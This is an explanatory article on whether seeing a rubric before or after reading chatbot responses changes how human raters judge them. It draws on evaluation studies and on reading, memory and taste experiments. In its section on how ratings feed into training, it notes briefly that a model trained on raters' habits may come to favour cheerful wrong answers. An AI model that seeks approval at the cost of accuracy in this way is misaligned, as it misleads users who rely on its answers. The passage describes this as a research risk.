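# Does showing raters the rubric first change how they judge model outputs?

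## Rubrics, raters and what it means to show the criteria first

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called *raters* to judge the models' written *responses*. Raters often work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that usually describes what earns each score. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to education, where they were used to assess schoolwork, and report that they are now used in both testing and training models.

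Rating is *criteria-first* if raters see the rubric before they read the response, and *reading-first* if they see it afterwards. Criteria-first is the familiar arrangement. The rater manual in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that language models give, tells raters to read the whole manual before scoring any response and warns that the project will not accept work that departs from it. This is presumably because raters cannot apply criteria they have not seen. But a rater who knows what to look for may also read differently, and it is an open question whether the order changes what raters notice and reward in a response.

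### One response, rated twice

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their train leaves at 14:10, that the station is a 25-minute walk away, and that they'd like ten minutes to spare. They ask when to set off and request a one-sentence answer. The model replies: "Happy to help! Leave at 13:45 and you'll have a relaxed ten minutes on the platform. Do check the live departures before you go." The reply is friendly, but it uses three sentences and gives the wrong time, since a user who leaves at 13:45 reaches the station at 14:10, when the train departs.

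The rubric scores correctness, following the user's instructions, and tone, each from 1 to 5. One rater, Ana, reads the rubric before the response. She already knows that correctness is scored separately, so she stops at "13:45" and adds the 25 minutes herself to check it. She also counts the sentences. She gives 1 for correctness, 2 for instructions and 5 for tone.

Suppose instead that Ana reads the reply before she sees the rubric. She reads it much as the user would, finds it quick and pleasant, and forms a mildly good opinion of it. When she then sees the rubric, she may go back and do the sum, and end with the same scores as when the rubric came first. Or she may feel that she already knows the answer was fine, and give correctness a 4.

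Showing the criteria first could also make Ana's judgment worse. With three things to look for, she might overlook the tip about live departures, which the rubric doesn't cover but a real traveller could value. She might have noticed it if she had read without a list. An invented example can't show which effect is more common, but it does introduce terms for discussing them.

Ana's three separate marks are *analytic scores*, because she applies each criterion separately. If she applied all the criteria at once and gave the reply one overall mark, that would be a *holistic score*. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the education researcher Susan Brookhart. Chen and colleagues add a narrower kind of criterion, the atomic criterion, which can only be answered yes or no, such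 as "Is the reply one sentence long?" In *comparative judgment*, Ana would give no scores and would instead pick the better of two replies.

The generous 4 for correctness is an example of the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression, or the score on one criterion, influences the scores on others. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies the idea to generated text, where the most important case for chatbots is that raters mistake fluency for truth. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) reports that crowdworkers who scored several criteria together gave scores that varied less, which is a likely sign of the effect.

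Seeing the criteria first does not eliminate the halo effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included some responses that a model had written to a different request. These responses deserved low marks for relevance, but the instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though they had seen the list of error types before the request and the responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters had already formed a first impression, which influenced the separate marks. Their design could not show whether the influence would have been stronger if raters had seen the list later.

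*Agreement* is how far raters give the same judgment. Researchers usually correct it for chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. It can vary widely between criteria in the same rubric. In *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 trained raters scored 30 illustrated explanations of school science and mathematics problems. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, reached 0.84 on whether the reasoning was coherent but only 0.30 on whether the diagrams matched one another in style, although the training had focused on the visual criteria.

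*Validity* is how far a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. Twenty raters who all like the train reply agree perfectly, but they are all mistaken. Validity is much harder to establish than agreement because someone has to know the right answer independently of the ratings. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal work at three intended levels of quality, then tested whether 51 lawyers could recover that order. Comparative judgments, pooled by task, matched the intended ranking closely (a mean rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match), while rubric scores barely did (0.150). The gap was far smaller on single judgments, where comparisons were correct 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, against 50% for a coin toss. Even this measure of validity is imperfect, because the better texts were also longer. After reversing which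 text was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work. They add that in law length may be part of quality.

### How a rating ends up in a model

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to compare them. Records of which responses raters preferred are called *preference data*. Developers use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts raters' preferences and scores new responses accordingly. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the standard route, and notes a shorter one, direct preference optimization, which trains on the preferences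 without a separate reward model. On either route, the model can learn the raters' habits. If a few thousand raters give cheerful wrong answers a 4 for correctness, training will favour cheerful wrong answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions and interface design among the things that human judgments vary with, and the timing of a rubric's appearance on the screen is part of both.

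### Four comparisons that look alike

People who say that rubrics help or bias raters may mean any of four comparisons, only one of which is about whether raters see the rubric before or after they read the output.

The most familiar comparison is between using a rubric and using none. *ReportLogic* (2026) had people compare pairs of long research reports for the quality of their logic. With no guidance, their agreement was 0.37 on Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure. Fixed definitions of eight qualities raised it to 0.67, and checklists fitted to the particular question raised it to 0.71. Agreement rose a lot, but the judgments did not necessarily become more valid. This comparison also doesn't show whether it matters when raters see the criteria, because it tested having criteria against having none.

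Other studies compare different rubrics. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced annotators judge 100 cases with rubrics written by people and again with rubrics generated by a model. The annotators were less accurate with the generated rubrics. A model doing the same job also became less accurate, dropping from 83.0% to 54.0%. Huynh and colleagues edited rubrics to bring the scores of *autoraters*, language models that do a rater's work, closer to human scores. Representative examples and added context helped, while more complex criteria tended to hurt. Only the autoraters received the edited rubrics. The human scores came with the datasets, so the study could not show how changing a rubric affects the way a person reads.

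A form can also have the rater score each criterion and then give an overall score, or the reverse. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a method for judging machine translation, uses the first order, with annotators marking every error they find before they score the translation. The order of scoring is separate from whether raters see the criteria before the response. Ana could study the rubric, then read the response, and still enter her overall score before the three analytic ones.

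A direct test changes only the point at which raters see the rubric. All raters judge the same response using the same rubric and scoring form, but some see the rubric before they first read the response and others see it after.

### What "after" means, and how long it lasts

There are four ways to show raters the rubric after they read a response, depending on whether the response stays on the screen and whether they have already recorded a score. If the response stays, raters can reread it with the criteria in mind, so their second reading is effectively criteria-first. If it is gone, they have to apply the criteria from memory and can't assess anything they failed to notice. Raters who have recorded a score have something to defend or revise, while those who have only read the response have just an impression. A result from one version need not hold for the others. For example, an experiment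 that left the response on the screen and took no early score might find no effect of order because careful raters reread.

The other difficulty is that people cannot unlearn a rubric. If every item uses the same rubric, raters can read only the first response without knowing the criteria, wherever the criteria appear on the page. In Bi and colleagues' study, raters learned the rubric in a training session, practised on five explanations, and then saw the criteria beside every item, so they never read an item without knowing the criteria. Had the researchers skipped the training and held the rubric back, each of the 20 raters would still have made only one of their 30 judgments that way, for a total of 20 out of 600.

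Raters can keep reading outputs before seeing the criteria only if each task has its own rubric. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about pancreatic cancer, spells out for each question what an ideal answer must include or avoid. A rater could start each question there without knowing its criteria, but only if she graded one answer per question. Benchmarks usually need more than one, because they compare models. Each legal task in Yang and colleagues' study also has its own rubric, but every lawyer who used a rubric applied it to three versions of the work. At most 513 of the 1,539 rubric scores, a third, could have come from a lawyer who had not yet seen the criteria for that task.

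Even that count is too high, because those legal rubrics follow a pattern. They award points for structure, style and substance and deduct them for invented or irrelevant material. After a few tasks, an attentive lawyer could guess much of the next rubric before opening it.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment in which people rate language-model responses with the same rubric, some seeing it before they first read the responses and others after. A few studies come close.

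In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers compared pairs of AI-generated deliverables and chose the one they preferred. When the researchers then asked about criteria they might have forgotten, many admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet came from formulas or had been typed in by hand. This is consistent with the view that showing raters the criteria first helps, but no comparison group saw the criteria beforehand, so the bankers might have missed the same checks even with a list in front of them. Asking people what they forgot also encourages them to say they forgot something.

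*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) randomly assigned participants to three groups before collecting their preferences. One group received material meant to raise their confidence in a self-driving car, another received material meant to lower it, and the third received nothing. The analysis covered 146 people, who chose between pairs of driving videos. However, the material concerned the car's abilities rather than criteria for judging it, and participants did not judge any text.

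Hosking and colleagues come closest to testing this question. One group of raters saw a list of error types, read two responses, marked the errors in each and then gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. A separate group never saw the list and gave overall scores by whatever standards they thought important. In almost every category of error, the overall scores tracked the error marks more closely in the group that had checked for errors. Hosking and colleagues call this *priming*, meaning that exposure to an idea makes people more likely to use it in a later judgment. The average scores hardly differed between the groups, by at most 0.13 of a point across four models and a set of reference texts.

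So the list seems to have changed what the overall score depended on, without making raters much harsher or kinder. The comparison can't show how much of this came from seeing the criteria early, because the groups differed in several ways at once. One group was given criteria, marked errors before scoring and earned twice as much per pair, while the other gave only an overall score, without criteria. The error-checking group's scores may also have tracked the marks more closely because the same people supplied both. A rater in that group who mistook a true statement for a false one would tick the box and lower the score together, whereas the other group's scores were compared with marks made by different people.

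## Three views on when raters should see the criteria

Few people have argued about when someone rating a chatbot's response should see the rubric, so the relevant arguments come from research on hiring, university marking and language tests, where people have long asked a similar question. Some of that work favours showing judges the criteria first, some favours having them read first, and some suggests that the order makes little difference because judges reach a verdict in their own way and consult the criteria afterwards.

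### Criteria first

Raters who are given no criteria usually judge by their own. If one values brevity and another values warmth, they may score the train reply differently even though they agree entirely about what it is like. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, is sceptical of rubrics, yet he reports that university teachers regularly apply different sets of criteria to the same kind of assignment. Supporters of rubrics think a shared list of criteria solves this problem. In Yang and colleagues' summary of the supporters' case, a rubric limits raters' discretion to dimensions fixed in advance and leaves a record of why each response got its score.

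This is a good argument for having a rubric, but it doesn't settle when to show it, since raters who read the outputs first also get the shared list before scoring. The argument for showing it first also depends on the claims that people overlook what they haven't been told to look for, and that people who judge first can adjust the standard afterwards to favour the output they preferred.

The claim about overlooking is plausible, since few people do sums while reading a friendly message like the train reply unless they have a reason to. A reading-first rater can go back and check, but someone working through hundreds of responses may trust the first reading instead, especially when the responses are long. Rereading a forty-page contract could take an afternoon, compared with a few seconds for three sentences.

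A well-known experiment supports the claim about bending. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess either a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whichever qualities the man happened to have, though they did not think his qualities were better than those of a woman with the same description. In a later experiment, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared in that group. Uhlmann and Cohen concluded that the shifting criteria had helped cause the discrimination.

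The discrimination finding has not held up well. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reports a large replication, with Uhlmann on the team, that combined materials from the police chief study and a 2007 follow-up. This time male participants slightly favoured the woman, by 0.128 of a standard deviation, and female participants had almost no preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on which criteria participants thought important. Of the 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected male participants to prefer the man.

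Even so, participants who considered themselves highly objective did tend to choose criteria that suited one gender, this time the woman's. The replication therefore weakened the original account of sexism more than the broader idea that people fit standards to the candidates they favour. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the step most relevant to rubrics, in which participants committed to criteria before they knew who was applying, so the evidence for that step in hiring is still one small experiment from 2005.

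Better evidence for early commitment comes from outside hiring. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, asked people to evaluate scientific studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. The studies used either random assignment or statistical matching, and some participants had to say which method they thought was more valid before they learned the results. Participants who had not committed tended to fault a study's method when its results contradicted their beliefs about child care. For those who had, prior beliefs did not predict how they rated the evidence, and they changed their minds more in response to it. Tierney and colleagues, now including Ebersole, re-analysed the data and found the same effect.

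Ebersole's experiment is close to the comparison that matters for rubrics, because it varied whether people fixed their standard before or after they knew which verdict it would produce. But its participants chose and stated a standard, while raters usually just read someone else's rubric, which may bind them less. However, a rubric that someone else has fixed leaves raters less room to change the standard, whenever they see it. If the form gives correctness half the marks, Ana cannot read a reply and then decide that tone matters more. She can only choose how to interpret what the wording leaves open, such as whether a reply with the wrong time but a sensible tip counts as "partly correct".

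The criteria-first view is most open to challenge in its claim that showing criteria early stops raters from bending the standard. The claim is plausible when a rubric uses broad words such as "helpful" or lets raters choose the weights, and when raters might take sides, as with a response about abortion. It matters much less when the rubric is a list of yes-or-no checks on a reply about trains.

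Showing raters the rubric first also doesn't make them all judge alike. Erdosy (2001) notes that judgments of English learners' essays vary even when raters are told to use the descriptions on a rating scale. Supporters of showing criteria first can reply that raters would vary more without those instructions, but they cannot assume that two raters with the same rubric will interpret a response the same way.

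### Reading first

Sadler argues against judging work by a list of criteria fixed beforehand. He discusses university assignments with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and performances, and rubrics in which a marker scores each criterion separately. He argues that any such list is a sample from a much larger pool. He once collected more than fifty criteria for written work from published lists, and the collection was still incomplete, whereas essay rubrics commonly contain six to twelve. If markers apply a short list to enough essays, some will have important features that the list does not cover.

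Sadler thinks a longer list would not entirely solve the problem, because quality belongs to the work as a whole. Experienced markers sometimes find an essay brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or write an outstanding piece that fails to excel on some criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion without being good. Ana's rubric easily fails this test, because a reply that buried "13:35" at the end of a sixty-word sentence of pleasantries could earn full marks for correctness, instructions and tone and still be irritating to read.

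Sometimes a marker can name a quality that proves crucial to the judgment but was not on the list of criteria. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion. The marker must then either ignore it or break the university's implicit promise to students that only the listed criteria will count. Developers have made no such promise to a language model, so they could add the criterion, but they would then have to rescore earlier responses to keep the comparison fair.

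Sadler also doubts that criteria have a fixed meaning before anyone applies them. Teachers usually write rubrics in the abstract, and criteria that looked separate on paper overlap once marking begins. A marker who has already scored "organisation" and "argument" may have nothing left to score under "coherence". On this account, people work out what a criterion means partly by reading the work, and later research on criteria drift starts from the same idea.

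In *The method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Alastair Pollitt (2012) presents a method of assessment based on comparative judgment, in which judges choose the better of two pieces of work instead of marking each against separate criteria. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. A statistical model turns the judges' choices into a scale. In a common version, if two pieces have qualities *a* and *b*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Two equally good pieces each win half the time, while a piece one unit better wins about 73% of the time. The software finds the values that best fit all the choices, so it can rank the work without anyone defining quality. Pollitt's adaptive version also uses earlier choices to pair work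 that looks close in quality, because a judge's choice between two similar pieces is more informative than a choice between an excellent piece and a poor one.

Yang and colleagues draw on Pollitt to suggest that comparisons may preserve parts of expert judgment that are hard to list in advance, such as nuance and persuasive force. In their study of legal work, comparisons did better than rubric scores and took less than half the time. But this result is about comparing versus scoring, and a judge can compare two responses with or without a list of criteria, and can see the list before or after reading them. Pollitt's method gives reason to think that people can recognise quality without a list, but it doesn't show whether a list would have made their reading worse.

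Sadler's argument has a similar gap, because he contrasts a fixed list with an overall judgment and does not compare markers who see the list early with markers who see it late. His evidence is a set of observations he refined in conversations with academics, and he does not estimate how often each problem occurs. On his account, much of the loss happens when markers report their judgment, because they have to express it through the listed criteria and discard whatever does not fit. If Ana read the train reply first, noticed the tip about live departures and then had to fill in the same three boxes, the tip would still add nothing to the score. Reading the reply first can help only if the form has a place to record what she noticed, such as an overall score or a space for comments.

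The premise most open to doubt is that seeing the criteria early narrows what people notice. Sadler's markers knew the criteria before they began, yet they were still troubled by emergent criteria, which are qualities they noticed that were not on the list. These markers were academics reading work in their own fields. A crowdworker with a minute for each response may have less attention to spare for such qualities, but that is a guess, and Sadler offers no evidence on crowdworkers.

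He also limits his claims to open-ended work. He excludes technical tasks where the criteria cover every aspect of quality, such as a solution that has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. Chatbots do both kinds of task, sometimes in the same reply. A rater can check the train reply with the subtraction that gives 13:35, and judging the reply as a whole won't improve on that. For a letter of condolence, a list of criteria might leave out most of what matters.

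### Order matters little

On one view, raters form an overall impression as they read, choose a score that fits it, and then use the rubric mainly to check or defend that score. If so, changing when they see the rubric would change little except when they check or defend the score. Most of the evidence for this view comes from *think-aloud studies*, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers record and classify what they say.

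Tom Lumley used the method to find out what rating criteria mean to the people who apply them. In *The process of the assessment of writing performance*, four experienced raters thought aloud about 24 texts by adult learners of English and struggled to reconcile the wording of the scale with their initial intuitive impressions. The scale also could not cover every case, so raters had to devise ways of coping with the gaps (Lumley, 2002, *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*). The initial impressions were clearly powerful, but the raters would have had little to struggle with if they had used the scale only to justify them.

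For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities as each marked two pieces of written work by their own students and then gave a short interview. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly turned to them after reaching a decision, to refine, check or justify it. The lecturers also judged students against one another, although published criteria are supposed to make that unnecessary.

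Sadler describes the same habit from the marker's side. Some markers decide what grade a piece deserves and then adjust the scores on the separate criteria until the total agrees. They rarely change the overall judgment, because they have formed it over a long time with the work and it has become hard to shift. Sadler's account therefore gives only limited support to having raters read the work before they see the criteria. If markers who have had the criteria from the start still work backwards from an overall judgment, hiding the criteria may not change much.

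But not all raters work this way. In *Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria and its effect on the process*, Heidari, Ghanbari and Abbasi (2022) asked nine experienced teachers of English in Iran to think aloud while scoring one short student essay on two scales. On the scale that called for a single holistic score from 1 to 9, two raters chose a score and then looked up its description, four read the scale before they began, and three did not use it at all.

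The two raters who scored first each changed their score by one point after reading the description. One gave the essay a 6, read out what a 6 meant and raised the score to 7 because the writer's vocabulary was good. Their first impressions were roughly right by their own standards, but one point on a nine-point scale can decide which of two responses scores higher. Raters who consult a rubric after scoring can evidently use it to revise a score as well as to justify one.

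The other scale had five components: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). Four raters read the scale in advance, and two moved back and forth between the scale and the essay. When they came to mechanics, one rater from each group realised they had not paid it enough attention and went back to the essay to check. Heidari and colleagues suspect that raters neglect mechanics because it comes last on the scale. This counts somewhat against the criteria-first view, because one of these raters had read the whole scale beforehand and still paid too little attention to an item on it, and reaching that item on the form was enough to make both raters recheck the essay.

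The study cannot show whether these ways of working led to different scores. The raters chose their own method, so those who read the scale first may have differed in other ways too, and the study used only one essay. Heidari and colleagues report that scores differed significantly between the two scales, but they appear to have compared marks out of 9 with marks out of 100. Since the highest holistic mark was 7 and the lowest analytic mark was 40, a difference was certain. As percentages of the maximum mark, the two averages were almost the same, at 60% and 62%.

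Think-aloud recordings show the order of events well. If a lecturer announces a grade before opening the criteria, reading them did not produce the grade. Interviews are less reliable here because, as Bloxham and colleagues point out, what markers say about their marking often differs from what they do. But people can say aloud only what they are aware of thinking. A teacher who has used the same criteria for ten years may apply them without thinking, so what sounds like a general impression may be the rubric, internalized.

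Thinking aloud may also change the judgment. Bloxham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who did so became worse at recognising deep analogies between stories and paid more attention to surface features, although studies of school examiners concluded that thinking aloud did not significantly affect grades. Lecturers who know that a researcher will hear the recording may also talk partly for the researcher's benefit, or as if a second marker or an external examiner were listening.

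The larger difficulty is that a recording cannot show what a rater would have thought of an essay if the criteria had come later. None of these researchers withheld the criteria from some raters and showed them to others. The view that order matters little therefore depends on the untested premise that raters would form the same first impression whether or not they had seen the criteria. If the criteria shape that impression, order could matter a great deal even when every rater consults the rubric last. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, raters who had a list of errors to check gave overall scores that depended more on factual and other errors, which hints that this can happen. Timing should also matter least for experienced markers who already know the criteria. New crowdworkers with an unfamiliar rubric would be a better test, but the think-aloud studies did not include any.

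### Where the views part

The three views make different predictions about a batch of responses that each contain one fault the rubric covers and one merit it does not, like the wrong time and the useful tip in the train reply. Supporters of criteria first expect raters who see the rubric early to catch more of the faults. Supporters of reading first can accept this, but they expect the same raters to miss more of the merits. If order matters little, raters should catch about as many faults and miss about as many merits whenever they see the rubric. The first two predictions can both be correct, in which case the disagreement is about whether catching a fault is worth missing a merit. It may well be for a medical answer, but it may not be for a short story.

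What raters notice does not always affect their scores. Ana might spot the wrong time and forgive it because the reply is so friendly. Showing her the criteria first should make her scores depend more on the listed qualities, and those who favour reading the reply first expect unlisted qualities to lose influence as a result. If her overall impression determines all her scores, the three analytic scores should rise and fall with it whether she sees the criteria before or after the reply, and a developer who trains on them separately would be counting one opinion three times.

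The best remedy depends on the mechanism. If showing raters the criteria early works by directing their attention, a second reading with the rubric in hand could work nearly as well, though it would take more time. If it works by committing them to a standard, rereading would come too late because they would already have a favourite. Displaying the rubric first might not be enough, and raters might have to state what they will count as a serious fault before they see any response. If first impressions determine the score whatever the order, developers would do better to spend their money on training raters or asking them to compare responses.

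The views also differ on the value of agreement between raters. People who regard private standards as noise expect a shared rubric to bring raters closer to the truth as well as to one another. Sadler's argument suggests that raters can also agree because they have all left out the same thing. He observes that markers often agree on the overall grade while differing substantially on the separate criteria, so agreement on the total does not show that they saw the same strengths and weaknesses. How much disagreement matters depends partly on whether a project wants annotators to apply one standard or record their own views.

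The disagreement about completeness may be the easiest to narrow. If rubric writers can list everything that matters, raters gain little by reading responses before they see the rubric, because they will find nothing that isn't on the list. Sadler thinks a complete list is impossible for open-ended work, and his collection of more than fifty criteria suggests it is at least impractical. But that doesn't mean every rater should start without a list. Rubric writers could read many responses before they settle on the criteria, and raters could then see the rubric before they read anything. Sadler could still object that the next response may have a merit nobody has seen before, so the rating form would need a space for it.

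## Whether criteria given first change what people notice: reading experiments and mock juries

If seeing a rubric first changes what raters notice, a similar effect should appear whenever people learn what matters before seeing the material rather than afterwards. Psychologists have made that comparison since the 1970s, using stories, beer and trial evidence. None of their participants graded model outputs, but the experimenters controlled when each person got the information, whereas the lecturers and teachers in the think-aloud studies consulted the criteria whenever they liked.

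### A topic that comes too late

In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a taped description of washing clothes that never named the task. Listeners heard that they should arrange things into groups, that one pile may be enough, and that it is better to do too few things at once than too many. The passage is very hard to follow without knowing the topic. InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a revision page for school students, describes the design. Of the 52 participants, 18 learned the topic before hearing the tape, 17 afterwards and 17 never. All rated how well they had understood the passage, then had five minutes to write down what they remembered. Two judges scored each person's recall against a list of 18 ideas.

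*The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory*, a research review, reports that people who knew the topic of a passage before hearing it understood it better and remembered more of it than people in either of the other groups. Learning the topic afterwards did not help. People who learned it then had it in mind while writing down what they remembered, so the early group's advantage must have come from knowing it while they listened.

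The result supports showing raters the rubric first less strongly than it seems to, because Bransford and Johnson gave listeners a topic, which helps them understand a passage, rather than a criterion for judging it. They also wrote their passage to be obscure, whereas Ana can understand a reply about trains without help. Their experiment is more relevant to responses that a rater can barely follow, such as a proof or a tax calculation read by someone without the training. Seeing a rubric that names the crucial step beforehand might help that rater understand the response at all. If the rubric came afterward, the rater might remember too little of the response to apply it.

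When a text is difficult but not baffling, the timing of an introduction may change which parts people remember. In *Difference recall protocols for technical texts due to advance organizers*, Mayer and Bromage (1980) had 108 students read about a new computer programming language and gave them an "advance organizer", a short introduction to the main ideas, either before or after the text. The two groups remembered different kinds of content, and those who had the introduction first did well on the concepts.

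### Burglars and homebuyers

Assigning readers a role comes closer to giving them a rubric, because a role implies that only some details matter. In *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, Pichert and Anderson (1976) wrote a short story about two boys who skip school and look around one boy's house, which has a leaking roof, a damp basement, a coin collection and a side door that is always open. Some students read the story as a burglar would, some as a homebuyer would, and some with no assigned role. For a second story, about a remote island, the roles were a shipwrecked person and an eccentric florist.

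In the first of two experiments, 63 students rated how important each idea was to the story. Pichert and Anderson split the students with the same role into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings, which correlated at between 0.91 and 0.98. Averages of several people's ratings always agree more closely than individual ratings do. Across roles, the rank correlation averaged only 0.11. Students with the same role largely agreed on what was important, and their judgments depended heavily on that role. Supporters of rubrics hope a shared list of criteria will have much the same effect.

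In the second experiment, 113 other students read one of the stories, spent 12 minutes on a vocabulary test, and then wrote down what they could remember. They mostly remembered what mattered to their role, except for the homebuyers, whose recall was expected to follow the homebuyer ratings but did not. In a later paper, Anderson and Pichert suggest that students know less about buying property than about burglary. Raters might likewise get little guidance from a criterion they have never applied, however early they see it.

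A role could affect this kind of test at two points. It could steer attention during reading, so that a "burglar" takes in the open door but not the damp basement. It could also guide memory afterwards, so that the reader took in both details but recalls only the door. Psychologists call taking in a detail *encoding* and recalling it *retrieval*. The difference matters for rating because a late rubric can remind Ana of a wrong departure time that she took in but isn't thinking about when she scores. If she never took it in, she has to read the reply again.

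To separate the two, Anderson and Pichert (1977), in *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, asked 39 students to recall the house story twice. Before the second attempt, half of them switched from burglar to homebuyer or the reverse, but none saw the story again. The students who switched recalled an extra 7.1% of the information that had just become important, while those who kept their role recalled 2.9% less of the information that was still unimportant to them. The students who switched must have taken in details they hadn't reported the first time.

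In a second experiment, all 16 students switched roles. They gained 10% of the newly important information and lost 21% of what no longer mattered, though there was no comparison group. Anderson and Pichert also interviewed the students. All twelve who gave a clear answer about how the role had affected their reading described directing their attention to the important details. One had "blocked out everything except the specific things" that a homeowner would look for. The recall results suggest such blocking is less complete than it feels. Another student remembered the damp basement only on the second attempt, while mentally going through the upstairs rooms and asking whether anything was wrong with the house.

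These experiments showed that late information helps people recall a story, but they were a weak test of whether early information affects what people take in. Anderson, Pichert and Shirey (1979), in *Effects of the Reader's Schema at Different Points in Time*, designed a better one. They gave each of 215 high-school pupils a role before reading, and half switched to the other role after the vocabulary test. Each pupil then recalled the story once. The table shows the share of the information that pupils remembered, by whether it mattered to their role while reading and to their role while recalling.

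| | Unimportant to the reading role | Important to the reading role |
|---|---|---|
| **Important to the recall role** | 41% | 51% |
| **Unimportant to the recall role** | 32% | 43% |

Information that mattered to the role pupils held while reading had an advantage of 10 or 11 percentage points, whichever role they held at recall. Information that mattered to the recall role had an advantage of 8 or 9 points, whichever role they had held while reading. The two effects were therefore additive and similar in size.

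Pupils who kept their role remembered 51% of what mattered to it and 32% of what didn't, a gap of 19 points. Pupils who were given a new role about 15 minutes after reading remembered 43% of what mattered to the first role and 41% of what mattered to the second, a gap of only 2 points. If raters are similar, a rubric shown soon after they read a response could help them recall much of what they weren't looking for, even if they can't see the response again.

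But the experiment can't settle whether early criteria help raters or narrow their view. Every pupil read the story in one role or the other, so the advantage of 10 or 11 points could mean that a role helps people take in details relevant to it, that it stops them taking in other details, or both. The argument for giving criteria first depends on the first effect, while the argument for reading first depends on the second. The pupils also didn't judge anything, and a pupil who remembered the leaking roof might still have thought the house was a bargain.

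Information given after reading also has to come soon if it is to change what people recall. Anderson and colleagues had another 71 students recall the story, then recall it again either in the same session or two weeks later. Of the details that were unimportant to the original role and missing from the first attempt, students who switched roles recalled 35% in the same session, and students who didn't switch recalled 6%. After two weeks the figures were 11% and 5%, and the gain was no longer statistically reliable. Baillet and Keenan (1986), in *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, repeated the switch with three stories and also found that it affected immediate recall. After a week it had no effect, and people still recalled more of what had mattered to the role they held while reading. Most raters score a response within minutes of reading it, but for someone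 who reads a batch in the morning and scores it in the afternoon, the delay falls between those tested in these studies.

Anderson and colleagues also explain why learning the topic late didn't help Bransford and Johnson's listeners. The washing passage made no sense without the topic, so listeners stored very little of it. The house story makes sense to anyone, and readers can store the leaking roof as a fact about a house even if they are reading from a burglar's perspective. Most chatbot responses are like the house story in that readers can understand them and store their details without being told what to look for.

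### Looking without seeing, and tasting with a warning

Memory is an indirect measure of noticing, because people can notice something and forget it. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 2013) tested noticing more directly. In the study, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

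People who favour reading first worry that a rater looking for listed faults might similarly look straight at an unlisted merit and not notice it. But every radiologist was searching for nodules, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have noticed the gorilla if they had just been looking at the scan. A gorilla is also much more unexpected to a radiologist than a useful tip in a reply about trains is to Ana, who has to read the sentence about live departures anyway, if only to count it. The risk is probably greater in a long response that raters skim for the parts the rubric covers.

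A taste experiment comes closest to comparing criteria-first with reading-first rating, because two of its groups had the same information by the time they judged. In *Try It, You'll Like It* (2006), Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely offered drinkers in a pub ordinary beer and the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned about it before tasting, and a third learned after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred. Learning about the vinegar before tasting made people significantly less likely to prefer that beer, while learning about it afterwards did not.

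Lee and colleagues concluded that hearing about the vinegar before tasting changed the experience of drinking the beer. If the drinkers had only marked the beer down for containing vinegar, the timing of the warning should not have mattered. Knowing about the vinegar did not make them better judges, since those who tasted without knowing had often liked the beer with vinegar.

Parts of a rating similarly depend on the rater's experience of reading. Suppose Ana's rubric deducts marks for filler. If she reads the rubric first, "Happy to help!" may irritate her immediately. If she reads the reply first, she may find the greeting pleasant and then have to decide whether something she enjoyed counts as filler. The time in the reply, 13:45, is wrong however she reacts to it. Seeing the criteria first may therefore affect scores for tone, warmth or humour more than scores for facts, and it is harder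 to say which of two scores for tone is valid.

### Jurors who hear the law first

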